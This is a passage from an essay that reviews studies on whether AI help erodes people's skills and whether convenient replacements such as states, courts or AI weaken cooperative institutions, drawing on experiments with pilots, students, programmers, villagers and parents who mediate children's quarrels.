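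Among airline pilots, some skills have held up much better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without its automation. Most could still control the plane by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven misjudged where to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and only one avoided every error of this kind.

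The researchers also secretly made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so automation may not have caused some of these errors. But a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern. They trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the plane held up well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and picturing where the plane was. Watching the automation may not prevent this decline, because attention drifts. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more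 navigation errors.

### Never acquiring it

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested high-school students on mathematics after taking away the AI they had practised with. Some had used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others a tutor that gave hints and was designed to protect learning. Nearly a thousand students took part, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the tutor. Without the AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who never had it, a harm the tutor largely avoided.

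The loss did not show in the practice scores. A manager who judged a trainee negotiator by the deals she made with AI help could miss a similar loss.

Adults learning a new skill at work show a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Both groups took a 27-point quiz without AI immediately afterwards, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The AI group had also not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. This fits Huang and Vishnoi's assumption that people learn from their own mistakes.

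How people used the AI seemed to matter. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more curious.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a situation closer to living with an agreement that somebody else made. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, either with an AI agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their code much less well. All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students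 whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

Joe and Marta could face the same problem with an agreement their assistants wrote. The ten o'clock rule might be better than one they would have found themselves. But if Joe moves to the night shift, they will have to change the rule without knowing what the assistants traded off to reach it.

These studies are short, and people might catch up over a longer period. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, searched eight years of records from 10,419 competitive programmers for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, stronger signs went with slightly slower improvement in contests. Among those who had also entered elite competitions that ban AI, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Yao suggests that the elite competitors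 use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The records can't confirm this, because they don't show who used AI, and the elite competitors differ from other users in many ways.

### Losing confidence

Someone who has lost confidence, like Priya, may still have the skill but avoid using it. The fractions experiments come closest to measuring this, because Liu and colleagues counted how often people skipped a problem. In the second experiment, they also asked participants how they had used the AI.

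| How people had worked | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, mostly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, asked for hints | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, didn't use it | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for answers gave up most often, possibly because being given solutions made them less willing to try. But the last row is a reason for caution, because people who ignored the AI solved far more problems than those who never had it, even though both groups worked alone. So at least part of the difference between the rows probably comes from the kind of people in each group. People may also have skipped fraction problems more out of boredom than self-doubt.

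AI can also make people too confident. Yao describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after the AI had made mistakes. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were more realistic, since those who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't.

The available evidence on negotiators' confidence is about preparing for a negotiation. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared a specialised AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT and a plain handbook among 267 people. The coach reduced fear more than ChatGPT did, but the handbook left people feeling more capable than either. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, explains that people wanted an overview first, but the coach gave them advice one step at a time. Every group had some help, so the experiment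 can't show whether AI lowers confidence compared with no help.

Professional negotiators worry about relying on AI. One of the humanitarian negotiators interviewed for *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) feared that "all these tools will shrink our brains". In *How AI Damages Work Relationships*, Gallo (2026) raises a similar concern about conflict-resolution skills at work. These are informed opinions, not measurements of lost skill.

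### How negotiating differs

Whether these findings apply to negotiating and mediating depends partly on how people get feedback and practice and who they need to work with.

| Task | When people learn how well they did | Practice outside work | Needs a skilled counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Often never, because missed growths stay hidden | None | No |
| Flying by hand | Usually within seconds | Very little | Partly, for a co-pilot |
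| Programming | Often within seconds, from error messages | Some | Usually not |
| Negotiating | At once if talks fail, seldom if a better deal was possible | Daily, in small matters | Yes |
| Mediating | Often months later, if the agreement breaks down | Some, among friends and family | Yes, the disputants |

Feedback affects whether people notice a skill slipping. If Joe sounds accusing, he will see it in Marta's face. But if he agrees to ten o'clock without asking about Fridays, he may never learn that he missed an easy trade, just as doctors can't see the growths they missed. I therefore expect people to notice when they have become ruder but not when they have become worse at finding trade-offs, which AI mediators already did better than human ones.

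Everyday practice should protect basic skills such as apologising, which may be as automatic for most people as steering was for the pilots Casner and colleagues studied. The mental work of a long negotiation is more like navigating without the flight computer, because a mediator has to remember what each side has offered, work out what should happen next, and notice when one side's account no longer makes sense. Aviation rules treat the two kinds of skill differently. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

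If AI also reduces everyday contact, it may remove some of this protection. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), programmers reported that when they worked with AI, they talked problems through with colleagues less often but solved hard problems alone about as often as they did without it. AI could therefore reduce someone's practice with people even if the technical part of their job stays the same.

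The biggest difference is that a negotiator needs someone to negotiate with. Suppose each of two neighbours has a 90% chance of handling a quarrel well, independently of the other, and years of AI help reduce each chance to 80%.

| What a settlement needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both neighbours handle it well | 81% | 64% |
| At least one handles it well | 99% | 96% |

If both neighbours have to handle the dispute well, a loss of 10 points each reduces the settlement rate by 17 points. If one patient neighbour can make up for the other, the rate falls by only 3. Hot-tempered disputes may be closer to the first case, since one person can ruin the conversation, and misunderstandings may be closer to the second. A researcher who tested Joe only against a trained actor could miss this effect.

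### Tests of unaided negotiation

I have found no study that tests how people negotiate on their own after weeks of AI help with their disputes. A few studies come close, and they show little sign that people lose the skill.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played trading games in which they could use an AI adviser, coach or delegate. Those who asked the adviser for a proposal sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time, which left them little to practise. Yet the offers people made without AI resembled those of people who had no access to it. But each person played only three games, each with a different kind of help, and people chose when to do without it, perhaps when an offer was easier to make.

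AI feedback on a first negotiation may help with the next one, as it did for buyers in *ACE* (2024), though they had already done somewhat better before any feedback. If people can learn part of the skill that quickly, they may also be able to relearn it quickly.

Call-centre work is closer to negotiating and mediating than programming is, because it involves dealing with other people. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre workers who had an AI assistant. When the assistant broke down, the workers still handled chats faster than they had before they used it. They may have learned from its suggestions or from months on the job. Faster chats also don't necessarily mean that more customers were satisfied.

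AI help with difficult writing may have little lasting effect on people's skills, good or bad. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing on tasks like performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. Bolton and Katok found that bargainers learned more slowly when an arbitrator was available, but that arbitrator gave no advice and was never removed.

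A good test would have to be large. Suppose people without AI settle 78% of disputes and people who have lost it settle 70%. Researchers would need about 470 independent disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to keep people from secretly using AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of programmers in the no-AI group used it anyway. Researchers could prevent this by having people negotiate face to face with their phones put away.

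### Where beginners learn

Even if experienced mediators keep their skills, someone has to replace them when they retire. Yao describes how robotic surgery disrupted the training of surgeons. An expert at the console could control the whole operation without relying as much on others, so trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn, but it became harder for the hospital to train the next expert.

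Legal work offers a more direct test. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao also summarises, AI improved the documents that patent lawyers drafted. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better than the control group on average, but their scores were more often poor or good. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A law firm that looked only at the average would miss the juniors who were falling behind. Drafting a patent is solitary work, so the experiment is weak evidence of how juniors learn to deal with an angry opponent.

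Beginners in medicine may benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference. Trainees also still perform the procedure themselves when an AI points things out on the screen, whereas a trainee mediator has nothing to do if an AI settles the dispute.

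Suppose a mediation centre handles 80 routine and 20 hard cases a year. Its volunteers each take five cases a year for 20 years, but they must first help with 40 routine cases. The centre has enough routine cases to train two people a year, more than it needs. Then an AI takes 70 of the routine cases. The remaining ten are enough to train one person every four years, so the centre eventually has five mediators, who can handle 25 cases a year between them. That is slightly fewer than the 30 cases left to people, and a quarter of the 100 they would have to handle if the AI failed.

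Whether these skills fade depends on which cases the AI takes. Walmart's bot mostly negotiated contracts that nobody had negotiated before, so it took no training away from junior buyers. An AI that handled refunds for a mediation centre's most experienced volunteer might even free her to teach. Skills are at risk when the AI takes the cases beginners used to learn on. The American Arbitration Association's tool might do this if junior arbitrators used to start out on documents-only construction disputes. A centre could keep some of those cases for trainees, but it would have to accept slower and perhaps worse settlements while they learned, and the people in those disputes might prefer the AI.

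## Can institutions wither when something more convenient replaces them?

The mediation centre that lost its routine cases to an AI stayed open, but it could no longer have coped if the AI failed. Writers worried about this kind of decline long before computers, but the convenient replacement they had in mind was government. They argued that if government settles quarrels and looks after streets, people may stop organising to do these things themselves, and then need government even more. Researchers have since tested versions of this argument in villages and former kingdoms, where the replacement sometimes lasted for generations.

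### Tocqueville's spiral

In *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville marvelled at how readily Americans of the 1830s formed associations to put on entertainments, build churches and found hospitals, prisons and schools. When he first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he took it for a joke. He thought that in France each of them would have separately petitioned the government to keep watch on the public houses.

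Many of Tocqueville's countrymen believed that government should do more as citizens became less capable. He replied that this would make citizens even less capable, because the more government replaces associations, the more people lose "the notion of combining together" and the more help they need. Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation contains the same spiral, with an AI in place of the government. Tocqueville thought people learned the skill of combining in political associations. He called these "large free schools", in which members learned how a large group keeps order and how to put a common plan before their own wishes.

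His evidence was a traveller's comparison of countries. He observed that civil associations were rare wherever governments banned political ones, and he doubted this was an accident. But he also explained that people in such countries avoid all associations because they can't be sure which are legal. This is an effect of repression, so it provides little evidence about whether convenience also makes institutions wither.

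Tocqueville did not think that every go-between does harm. He thought newspapers let scattered people who wanted the same thing find each other. Readers could find a common purpose in a newspaper, but they had to pursue it together themselves. An AI that told Joe which of his neighbours also had trouble sleeping would be closer to such a newspaper than to a government.

### Taylor's premises

The philosophers Thomas Hobbes and David Hume argued that people in a large society need a state because they can't provide security and other shared goods for themselves. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor replied that the state may cause the inability that seems to justify it. He compared the state to "an addictive drug", much as Wirtz had called arbitration habit-forming. All four main premises of his argument are open to challenge.

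Taylor begins by assuming that people who have a state rely on it instead of on each other. Going to court is easier than working out a settlement, and someone who has paid their taxes may feel they have done their duty to the old and the sick. This is plausible, but it only establishes that the state displaces some cooperation. A resident who no longer has to sweep the street might run a football club instead, so people could cooperate as much as before on different things.

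Taylor also assumes that altruism and cooperation grow with use and decay without it. His main illustration is Richard Titmuss's study of blood donation. In England and Wales, where donors were unpaid, supply kept pace with demand from 1948 to 1968. The United States, where only 9% of donations were purely voluntary in 1967, had serious shortages, and Japan, where people bought and sold 98% of the blood, had worse ones. Taylor accepts that these figures fit his view but don't confirm it, since the countries differed in many other ways. The British case is also awkward for him because the donors gave their blood to a state health service, so government provision and altruism evidently coexisted there.

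Another premise is that people cooperate more readily when they see others do so willingly, and that the state leaves them fewer such acts to see. Taylor cites an experiment in which drivers were significantly more likely to stop for a woman with a flat tyre if they had just seen a man helping another woman change her wheel. But a state can also reassure people that others will cooperate. John Stuart Mill described workers who all want shorter hours but can't safely cut their own unless a law guarantees that their competitors will do the same. The Hokkaido students who cooperated more when others faced punishment seem to have been in a similar position.

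Finally, Taylor argues that states break up the small communities in which people know each other well enough to cooperate without a state. Many states founded after the Second World War deliberately weakened loyalty to ethnic and other groups to build a nation. But Taylor concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the state from those of industrial capitalism, and some states have governed through small communities instead of dissolving them.

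If the premises hold, Hobbes's grim picture of life without a state may describe only people who have just lost one. He imagined taking the state away but didn't compare the result with people who had never lived under one. Even if the argument is right, the loss of cooperation need not be permanent. The philosopher William Godwin, whom Taylor cites as a forerunner, expected people to learn to cooperate again after a difficult transition. Taylor admitted that he had given no conclusive evidence for his argument and doubted that anyone could.

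### Ostrom and the knowledge of rules

In *Crowding out Citizenship*, the political scientist Ostrom (2000) draws on a review by Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen to argue that outside help crowds out people's own motivation to cooperate when they feel controlled and strengthens it when they feel supported. In one example, 50.8% of respondents in a Swiss region said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. When the researchers added that parliament would pay every resident substantial compensation, only 24.6% agreed. The offer may have made a civic duty feel like a sale, though it may also have convinced people that the site was dangerous. Parents in Haifa may likewise have inferred from their small fine that being late wasn't serious.

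Ostrom's other concern is knowledge. She and her colleagues collected thousands of written cases of local people managing their own fisheries, irrigation systems or pastures. They found 27 types of rule about who could use a resource and more than 100 about how to share it. Many of these rules concern time, place or equipment instead of quantity, so users can easily see whether others are complying. For example, Joe can check a ten o'clock rule with a clock but would need a meter to check a decibel limit.

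In the 1960s and 1970s, many governments took control of forests and fisheries because they assumed that their users couldn't manage them. In many places the damage got worse. Weak and often corrupt agencies failed to monitor what had been community property, so in practice it was open to anyone. Ostrom fears that such policies also teach citizens to leave the design of rules to experts, and so destroy their capacity to experiment.

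These cases are better evidence against incompetent replacements than against convenient ones. A competent AI might manage a fishery better than the fishers had. The risk would come later, if the AI failed after the fishers had forgotten which of their old rules worked and why. Ostrom didn't want to leave everything to small groups either, since they can become petty tyrannies. She favoured a "polycentric" system, in which local, regional and national bodies overlap and each keeps some independence.

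### Firewood and three minutes of talk

In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) compared an outside rule with ordinary conversation. In 1998 they recruited 112 villagers in three parts of rural Colombia where people depend on local forests for wood and cutting too much harms their water or fish. This experiment is separate from the one on fines that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe.

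The villagers played in groups of eight. In each round, everyone chose how many months, up to eight, to spend collecting firewood, which earned them money but made the water worse for the whole group. If seven people chose two months each, the eighth could earn 776 pesos by choosing eight months or 652 by choosing three. Choosing eight instead of three lowered the earnings of each of the others from 606 pesos to 535. The group did best if everyone chose one month, when each person earned about 645 pesos. Purely selfish players would choose six months and earn about a quarter as much.

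Everyone played at least eight rounds without talking. Then nine groups got three minutes to talk before each later round. The other five groups still couldn't talk, but the researchers told them that a government rule now limited everyone to one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round and, if inspected, paid 100 pesos for every month over the limit. The penalty was too small to make selfish players obey, but it should have brought them down from six months to five.

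| Groups | Earnings per round before the change | Earnings per round after the change | Trend after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could talk | 370 | 471 | Stable |
| Had an outside rule | 377 | 449 | Fell from 537 in the first three rounds to 366 in the last three |

The rule helped almost as much as talking when averaged over all the later rounds, but its effect wore off. The villagers under the rule cut their firewood collecting from 4.3 months to 2.6 at first, then went back up to 4.1 as they got used to the weak penalties and realised that others were also breaking the rule. By the end, they earned less than the 403 pesos they had made in the last rounds before the rule. Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out concern for the group, because the villagers' choices had moved much closer to what a selfish player would do.

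Part of that shift comes from how selfishness is measured. The fine lowers the number of months a selfish player would choose, so villagers who ignored it and collected as much as before would count as more selfish. The fines also explain part of the fall in earnings. Someone who exceeds the limit by 3.1 months pays about 20 pesos a round on average, roughly half of the 37-peso drop.

One of the five groups, however, kept to the rule and was earning 641 pesos a round by the end, almost the maximum, while the other four averaged 296. Whatever persuaded that group to adopt the rule could matter more than the rule. The other groups might also have followed it if they could have discussed it, but no group had both the rule and a chance to talk.

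The researchers never lifted the rule, so the experiment can't show whether the villagers would have recovered. It does suggest that a building with a noise problem might reasonably have its AI call a weekly three-minute meeting, especially if the alternative is a noise limit that the AI rarely enforces.

### Two states that disappeared

History offers something closer to a withdrawal test, because some states vanished and left the descendants of their subjects living beside people whose ancestors hadn't been subjects. Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, studied the Kuba Kingdom, which an outsider named Shyaam founded in Central Africa in the early seventeenth century. It had taxes, a police force, juries and courts of appeal. The Lele lived across one of the rivers that marked its borders. They shared the central Kuba's ancestry but never had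 a centralised state.

The researchers tested 499 people in the city of Kananga, where descendants of both sides now live under the same authorities. Each person sat alone in a tent with thirty 100-franc notes and a die with three black and three white faces. Before each roll, they decided in their head which colour stood for themselves and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. They then put one note in their own envelope or the other party's, depending on the colour rolled. Nobody could prove that any individual had cheated, but players gave away an average of 1,002 francs, when honest players would have averaged 1,500.

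Kuba descendants gave 112 francs less than everyone else. When Lowes and colleagues compared the central Kuba with the Lele alone and adjusted for age, sex and the year of the test, the gap was 165 francs. In another game, 10.0% of the Kuba pocketed money they were supposed to divide, compared with 3.8% of the others. The sample included only 80 Kuba, so the 10.0% is eight people.

Lowes and colleagues favour an explanation from an economic model by Guido Tabellini, in which parents put less effort into teaching honesty if the state will make their children behave anyway. Suppose a parent counts a child's cheating as a loss of 10 and can prevent it with 3 units of effort on moral education. If an untaught child has a 50% chance of cheating, the expected loss is 5, so the lessons are worth the effort. If courts and police reduce that chance to 20%, the expected loss is 2, so the lessons are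 no longer worth it. Consistent with this, Kuba parents rated obedience and rule-following as less important to teach than other parents did, while the two groups didn't differ significantly on traits such as imagination.

*The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) reports that a strong state had the opposite legacy in Vietnam. The study compares villages on either side of an old boundary. Dai Viet, the northern Vietnamese state, organised the land east of the boundary into administrative villages in 1698, about 150 years before French colonisation. The Khmer (Cambodian) state had ruled the land to the west loosely through local patrons, and Dai Viet organised villages there only a few decades before the French arrived. Dell and colleagues argue that political accidents at the two courts caused the delay, so villages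 close to the boundary should otherwise have been similar.

The French abolished the old institutions, and both sides have had the same formal government ever since. Yet between 1969 and 1973, people on the eastern side were nearly twice as likely to take part in local civic organisations. They were also more likely to attend local government meetings, and their organisations were more likely to help needy households. A general fondness for government doesn't seem to explain these differences, because people on the eastern side had a more negative view of the national government. Household consumption there is about a third higher today.

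### Why the legacies differ

Dell and colleagues think that village self-government made the difference. Dai Viet set each village a quota of taxes and soldiers, and an elected village council had to divide the burden. Villagers also had to organise public works and keep registers of people and property. The state in effect forced them to practise cooperation, and they kept the habit after the state was gone. One possible explanation for the damage done by the Kuba state is that its judges and police did this work for people.

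That contrast is less clear in the historical record. In the Kuba Kingdom, assemblies of relatives settled minor disputes, and clans and villages had their own courts, so the state hadn't taken over all dispute settlement. The two studies also differ in what they compared and measured.

| | Kuba Kingdom | Dai Viet |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Neighbouring peoples without a centralised state | Nearby villages long under Khmer patrons |
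| Work left to local people | Minor disputes | Sharing out taxes and military service, public works, record keeping |
| What researchers measured | Private honesty with money | Civic participation, local government and living standards |
| Legacy of the state | Less honesty | More participation and prosperity |

Both findings could hold for the same people. Villagers might run an irrigation scheme together very well and still keep a few extra banknotes when alone in a tent. The Vietnamese result shows that a state working through villages left more cooperation behind than one working through patrons, but not that it left more than no state would have. Lowes and colleagues also cite accounts that the stateless Lele had more quarrels and violence than the Kuba, so the Kuba's weaker norms of honesty came with a more peaceful society.

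The studies show that an institution's effects can outlast it by generations, for better or worse. But they cover only two states, so they can't establish which feature of a state determines whether its legacy is good or bad, and Dell and colleagues discourage general claims about strong states. If the deciding feature is self-government, an AI that limited the weekly hours of loud music in Joe's building and let the residents divide them up should leave a better legacy than one that ruled on every complaint.

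### The vanishing trial

In the United States, the civil trial has declined while the courts have stayed open. The legal scholar Marc Galanter reported in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that federal courts held 5,802 civil trials in 1962, which ended 11.5% of their civil cases. In 2002 they held 4,569, which ended 1.8%. In recent years, the share has been below 1%.

The percentages make the decline in trials look steadier than it was, because the number of cases grew about fivefold between 1962 and 2002. The number of trials rose for the first two decades and peaked at 12,529 in 1985, even as their share of cases fell. It then dropped by nearly two thirds by 2002, which is better evidence of decline than the falling share.

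Trials gave way to private settlements, arbitration and judges' rulings based only on written filings, among other things. Where settlements replaced trials, people relied less on a third party to decide for them, the reverse of what happened in Bolton and Katok's experiment. So an institution can wither while people's ability to reach agreements holds up or even improves.

The decline in trials hurts people who still need one. Lawyers learn to question witnesses and persuade juries mainly by doing it, and they now have far fewer chances. The decline could also reinforce itself, because a lawyer who has never tried a case may advise a client to accept a poor settlement out of fear of the courtroom, which leaves one fewer trial for other lawyers to learn from. But clients also settle because trials are slow and expensive, so a high settlement rate doesn't show that lawyers are afraid of going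 to trial.

The public also loses precedents, the earlier rulings people use to predict how courts will treat a new case. Trial verdicts rarely bind other courts, but appeals produce rulings that do, and a dispute settled privately never reaches an appeal. This loss can take decades to show. Suppose there are 100 useful precedents on some kind of building dispute, courts add ten a year, and a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year. The stock stays at 100. If settlements cut the number of new precedents to two a year, the stock shrinks towards 20.

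| Years after the supply falls | Useful precedents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 20 | 30 |

There is a natural check on this decline. As the law becomes less clear, the two sides are more likely to disagree about who would win, as the builder and the homeowner did, and so more likely to end up in court, where the ruling sets a new precedent. Private arbitration can remove this check, because cases that fail to settle go to an arbitrator whose award binds only the parties. The American Arbitration Association's past construction awards guide its AI arbitrator, but they are in the association's files, not the public law reports. Whether public courts ought to decide such disputes is also a moral question, but the supply of precedents matters even to people who would rather settle.

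### AI and the life of institutions

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey go much further than Tocqueville or Taylor. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By institutions they mean the shared norms and values that govern a field such as law or medicine and that organisations such as courts and hospitals put into practice. They argue that people lose expertise when they hand skilled work to AI, and lose their sense of common purpose when they deal with software instead of each other. They add that automated decisions remove the moments of reflection and conflict in which an institution adapts. When members of a residents' association argue about whether drum practice counts as noise, for example, they are also working out what their rules are for.

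Some of these claims have more data behind them than others. Experiments in schools and software support the claim about expertise, at least for beginners, but experiments in medicine have had mixed results. The two-week break from ChatGPT is some evidence that AI displaces contact between people. The claim about adaptation, which the death sentence most depends on, rests mainly on sociological theory. Hartzog and Silbey themselves describe adaptability as the great strength of institutions. One of their examples is the March of Dimes, an American charity that fought polio until a vaccine had largely succeeded, then turned to birth defects and premature birth. Institutions that can survive the loss of their original purpose might also survive AI, unless AI damages their ability to change, which nobody has yet measured.

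Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, who worry about AI's effect on democracy, acknowledge in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that easier coordination may also make new kinds of institution possible. The consultation in Bowling Green is a modest example.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn that AI could overload institutions, because it makes writing to them easy while their time to read stays limited. A carefully argued three-page letter used to show that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. If every resident's assistant can produce one in seconds, the association's volunteers will have more to read and less idea which complaints are serious. They may give up because too many people turn to the association, whereas Tocqueville feared that too few would. Each letter may be honest and reasonable, so making the AI better behaved wouldn't solve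 the problem.

### Would an organisation notice?

An essay in Social Europe argues that institutions lose their abilities faster than individuals do, and without warning. Someone who relies too much on a tool can notice and stop. A ministry that replaces junior staff with AI saves money at once, while its output holds steady. The harm appears years later, when the AI makes a mistake and too few experienced people are left to catch it. By then, the manager who made the cuts may have moved on. Much of the lost knowledge was never written down, such as which precedent fits an odd case or which line in a budget hides a problem.

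The reasoning about incentives is persuasive, but the essay has no data on how fast institutions or individuals decline. Individuals may also be worse at noticing the decline than it assumes. The people in Anthropic's market who had a weaker AI bargaining for them didn't realise they were getting worse deals. Organisations can also do things that individuals seldom do, such as testing their staff every year.

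A simulation by Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis shows one way such a decline might happen. Building on earlier work with software engineering teams, it modelled how the knowledge of individuals, teams and AI might interact over five years. According to *AI*, a McCombs School of Business summary of the research, the simulated teams at first became 12.5 times as productive with AI. Their performance began to fall after six months, and three years later they were only three times as productive as at the start. AI had helped each member specialise so deeply that they struggled to explain their work to one another. After five weeks, the teams were already forgetting shared knowledge faster than they gained it.

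This result comes from a simulation and depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly people learn and forget. The simulated teams remained three times as productive as before they had AI, so their managers might reasonably have kept it. But the timing suggests that a decline could go unnoticed, because the teams' shared knowledge was shrinking between the fifth week and the sixth month while their output was still rising.

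The Social Europe essay proposes that institutions track a "dependency index", the gap between what their staff can do with AI and without it. This would be better than tracking output alone, but the gap also widens whenever the AI improves. Suppose the residents' association collects 90% of its dues with an AI and 60% in a trial month without it. If an update to the AI raises the 90% to 95%, the gap grows from 30 points to 35, even though the residents are as good at collecting dues as before. The 60% is a better measure of the residents' own ability, especially when compared with the figure for a similar association that never used the AI.

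## When does help build people's ability to coordinate?

If a residents' association found that its members had become worse at collecting dues, it could switch the AI off or change what the AI does. Parents have a similar choice when their children quarrel. They can stay out of it, or they can help without deciding the outcome. In 1974 the psychiatrist Rudolf Dreikurs and two co-authors recommended staying out, or "benign neglect". They argued that children fight mainly to get a parent's attention and, as in the crowding-out argument, that parents who decide the outcome keep children from learning to settle their differences.

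### Parents who mediate

Siddiqui and Ross (2004), in *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention in Children's Disputes*, recount Dreikurs's advice and test an alternative. They recruited 48 Canadian mothers, each with two children, aged about eight and a half and five and a half on average. They taught a randomly chosen half of the mothers to mediate, which took at most an hour and a half. A mother first gets the children to agree on ground rules, such as no interrupting. She then asks what each child wants, helps each understand the other's reasons and feelings, and lets them look for a solution. A week later, each family discussed a recurring quarrel, such as who gets the television remote.

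| Who suggested the solution | Mothers trained to mediate | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 | 8 |
| Older child | 14 | 10 |
| Younger child | 7 | 1 |
| Two people together | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1 |

The younger children, who usually have less power in these quarrels, gained the most. They also became more willing to settle quarrels without help. When asked who should resolve them, 58% said the children should, compared with 21% of younger children in the other families.

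Mediation took an average of 7.9 minutes, compared with 5.1 without it. It also didn't clearly end the quarrel. A month later, 10 of the trained mothers and 14 of the others said it had come back, a difference that could easily be chance. And since the mothers were in the room, the experiment couldn't show what the children would do alone.

In *Training parents to mediate sibling disputes affects children's negotiation and conflict understanding*, Smith and Ross (2007) randomly assigned whether parents in another 48 families learned to mediate, then watched the children negotiate by themselves. Children whose parents had learned to mediate were less negative towards each other, knew more about how their sibling saw the quarrel, and better understood that blame depends partly on how people interpret what happened. Their parents also reported more compromises, though parents who have just taken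 a course may be inclined to see improvement.

This is close to a withdrawal test, and it found the opposite of crowding out. But the other children's parents intervened as usual, often by deciding the matter themselves. So the result shows that mediating leaves children more able than deciding for them does, but not that it leaves them more able than no help would.

Leaving children to settle their own conflicts also has problems, at least when they are small. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) found that younger pairs of siblings behaved more antagonistically when their parents stayed out of a conflict. Older pairs were less close when their mothers intervened in any way. This suggests that parents should help less as children get older, although mothers may also intervene more when older children already get on badly.

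Adults such as Joe and Marta have mostly learned what these children were learning, so they may have less to gain. The studies apply better to beginners, such as a volunteer at a mediation centre or someone sharing a flat for the first time.

### Practice with a simulated opponent

An AI can also help before a dispute, by playing the other side. In an experiment in *Rehearsal* (2023), 40 American adults watched a four-minute video on conflict resolution and got a list of strategies. Half of them then practised on a chatbot that acted out quarrels, such as an argument with a roommate, and showed them how the other person might respond to different messages. Everyone then argued by text, without help, with a researcher who didn't know who had practised.

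| Average uses in ten messages | Video and list only | With practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing what each side needs | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and other uses of power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rights or rules | 0.5 | About 0 |

People who had practised the strategies averaged 13.8 out of 20 on a quiz about them, and the others averaged 11.3, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those who had practised were clearly better at using the strategies in an argument. One person who had only watched the video wrote that reading about the strategies was easy but that they were "a lot harder to implement and stick to".

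This was a true withdrawal test, but the conditions were favourable. The researcher who played the opponent followed the same theory of conflict as the chatbot, answering threats with threats and softening when people kept cooperating. Marta might not be so predictable. The test also came straight after the practice, and it counted the tactics people used rather than the settlements they reached.

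An ordinary chatbot made a poor practice opponent because it gave in too quickly, offering solutions even when the user had done nothing to earn them. The researchers had to make it judge how well the user was handling the conflict before it replied. Someone who rehearsed with a chatbot that gave in easily might wrongly conclude that any approach works.

Practice also seems to need feedback. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors talk to simulated patients, with or without AI feedback. They concluded that the feedback was critical for meaningful improvement. *ACE*, which describes the negotiation coach whose feedback helped buyers in their next negotiation, cites earlier research that people don't learn bargaining tactics from experience alone. If so, leaving Joe and Marta to fight it out might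 teach them less than Dreikurs hoped.

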